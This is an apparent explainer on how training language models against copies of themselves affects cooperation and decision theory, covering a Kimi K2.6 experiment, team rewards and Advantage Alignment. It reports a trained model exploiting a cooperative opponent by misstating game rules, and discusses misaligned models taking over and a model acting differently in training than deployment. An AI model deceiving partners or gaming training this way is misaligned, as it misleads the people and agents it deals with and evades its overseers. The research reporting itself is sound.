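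Another approach is to let agents see how similar they are. In an example from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player can give the other 3 by cooperating or keep 1 by defecting. Each has a threshold and cooperates if a measured difference between the players is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between their thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time and gains an average of 0.2. But its partner then defects 10% of the time, so the player also loses an average of 0.3.

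Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. In the paper's experiments, agents that started with random policies generally ended up defecting, but agents that had first practised cooperating with copies and doing whatever worked best against random policies reached partial cooperation.

### The Kimi K2.6 experiment

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more* (August 2026) tested whether training against copies also changes a language model's views on decision theory. The experiment trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The prompts described situations such as two fishing boats on one lake or two stalls at a fair, and told the model that the other player was another instance of itself with the same prompt. In some of them, a lone defector got 10 instead of 2. None used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory",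 but Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma.

At each of 70 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer's reward was its average against the other 15, and a version of GRPO used these rewards to train the model. If 14 of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator gets 0.73 and each defector gets 1.87. The group's average is 0.88, so training makes cooperating less likely and defecting more likely. Comparing every pair of answers gives steadier results than splitting them into pairs, because two cooperators might be paired by chance and look successful.

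In a sample from the first step, the model reasoned that both stallholders would choose alike, and kept its price at the standard level. In a sample from the last step, it reasoned that cutting the price would pay more whatever the other did. The theory predicts this change. More surprisingly, the model's general opinions also changed. When asked an open question about which decision theory is correct, the trained model named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before, in 1,000 samples.

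They also used 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a benchmark on decision theory. On 24 of them, the model switched from an answer that fits only evidential decision theory to one that fits only causal decision theory. It switched the other way on just 2. Only 3 of the 24 questions concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved predictors, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts like the lifting game, and 3 were abstract.

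The new opinion depended on how the authors asked. Before training, the model never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many users favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, the model answered no all 20 times before and after training. This makes it harder to conclude that training gave the model a single new view.

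The experiment shows only that the effect is possible. It was designed to make the effect easy to observe, with a simple environment and one model. Commercial models are unlikely to train on games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma so closely. In more varied environments, the pressure towards causal reasoning may be weaker and noisier, but the total amount of such training could be much larger. Developers might also easily override the effect by training for the attitudes they want. The paper gives no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in practice.

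### Rewarding the team

Several commenters on the Kimi post replied that developers can reverse the pressure to defect by rewarding the copies jointly. Suppose each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Against a copy that cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating now earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 and defecting earns 0.9. Sampling the copies' actions separately no longer favors defection, because each copy's reward includes the effect of its action on the other. One commenter in Mallen's thread replied that this changes the reward structure, not the decision theory, since a causal reasoner would also cooperate for a shared reward.

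Team rewards work well when an agent plays with copies of itself but can leave it defenceless against other agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models against themselves in three repeated games. When each player received only its own reward, models from several families became greedy in all three games.

In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins, which are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. The table shows average rewards per round for agents based on one small model when they played with themselves and against greedy agents.

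| Trained with | With itself | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

*Advantage Alignment* teaches an agent to reciprocate. Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the agent's and its partner's advantages in round t. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's action in proportion to A₁(t). Advantage Alignment instead uses

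A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well so far, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the partner.

This depends on repeated rounds, because an agent can't reciprocate in a single round with a stranger. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished agent doesn't need it. Piche and colleagues report that 2 of 8 runs still became greedy, and that all three runs using the same settings with a model from another family broke down.

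Agents also practised with earlier versions of themselves. In a game without messages, this raised the average reward from about 83, close to what greedy play earns, to 111. But without the extra term for the partner, agents became greedy even when they practised with past versions, so variety among training partners did not remove the incentive to defect.

### Wider effects of training against one kind of opponent

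A model can also learn to defect when its opponent is not a copy. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a language model to maximise its reward in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and became consistently more selfish in tests unlike the training game, including a questionnaire on narcissism and the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say.

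The two experiments found different side effects, which probably have different causes. If an opponent cooperates regardless of what the model does, defecting earns the most under both causal and evidential decision theory, so Jiao and colleagues' model could have learned the right response to an unusually generous partner and then applied it too widely. Kimi learned a response that lowered its own average reward, and the side effect was a change in its opinion about how to reason. Neither experiment shows that a model with one side effect would also have the other.

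A model can learn to exploit or to cooperate depending on its opponent. When Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily, it learned to exploit that model, sometimes by misstating the rules about whose coins were worth more. The same kind of learner became cooperative when trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, because that agent retaliated against greed. The mix of opponents in training may therefore affect a model's social behaviour far beyond the game, though the evidence for this so far comes from only a few models.

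### Whether separate sampling matches deployment

The 1.8 for defecting is a correct estimate of what one copy earns if it defects while the others keep cooperating 90% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right thing to measure.

Some consider it accurate for deployment, where copies usually draw their answers separately too. One copy's choice does not cause another's, and someone who knows the policy learns nothing about one copy's answer by seeing another's. A commenter on the Kimi post called the fall in average reward a failure of the training algorithm. Others replied that the trained policy does better against any fixed opponent. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, the original policy earns 0.9 and always defecting earns 1.8.

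According to the Kimi paper, some ways of taking over may be harder for misaligned models that reason causally, but these models may also fight one another more often and overlook important ways to avoid very bad outcomes.

The opposing argument is that developers deploy a policy, not a single action, so a change in training affects every copy at once. Copies may also act more alike in deployment than in training. If developers turn off random sampling, two copies with the same prompt should usually give the same answer, whereas in training at 90% cooperation, one copy cooperates and the other defects in 18% of pairs. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggests linking the copies' random choices in training so that they always act alike. Cooperating would then earn 1 and defecting 0, and the pressure to defect would disappear. The commenter acknowledges that developers don't normally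 train models this way.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose a learner that predicts its own actions along with everything else. It can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, and so cooperate with a copy of itself. They argue that this is rational for agents that share an origin or have arrived at similar solutions. Their guarantees apply to idealised agents that initially give some probability to the true description of the world, including themselves, and they do not show that ordinary training produces such agents.

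The way developers calculate rewards also affects what an agent learns. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer scores the choice in Newcomb's problem before opening the box, it may treat taking one box as evidence that the box is full and give that choice the higher score. The agent would then learn to take one box, even from separate samples.

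A model that understands its training might also behave differently afterwards. Another comment on Redwood Research's blog suggests it could decide that its actions are evidence about its copies in deployment but not in training. Mallen considers this unlikely for a model that seeks only reward in its current episode. Training would remove any tendency to give up reward to cooperate with other episodes, and the model would have no reason to protect its way of reasoning for later. But Mallen thinks such a model might still change its decision theory after long reflection, or endorse evidential decision theory in conversation if it expected a reward for doing so.

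For developers, the right comparison depends on which partners the agent will meet. Suppose a share c of its partners in deployment are copies, and the rest cooperate at a fixed rate regardless of the agent's policy. If the agent cannot tell them apart, raising its probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 changes its average reward by 2c − 1. The best policy is therefore to always cooperate if more than half of its partners are copies, and to always defect if fewer than half are. Training with separate samples and individual rewards favours defecting in both cases. An agent that can recognise its copies does best by cooperating with them and defecting against everyone else.
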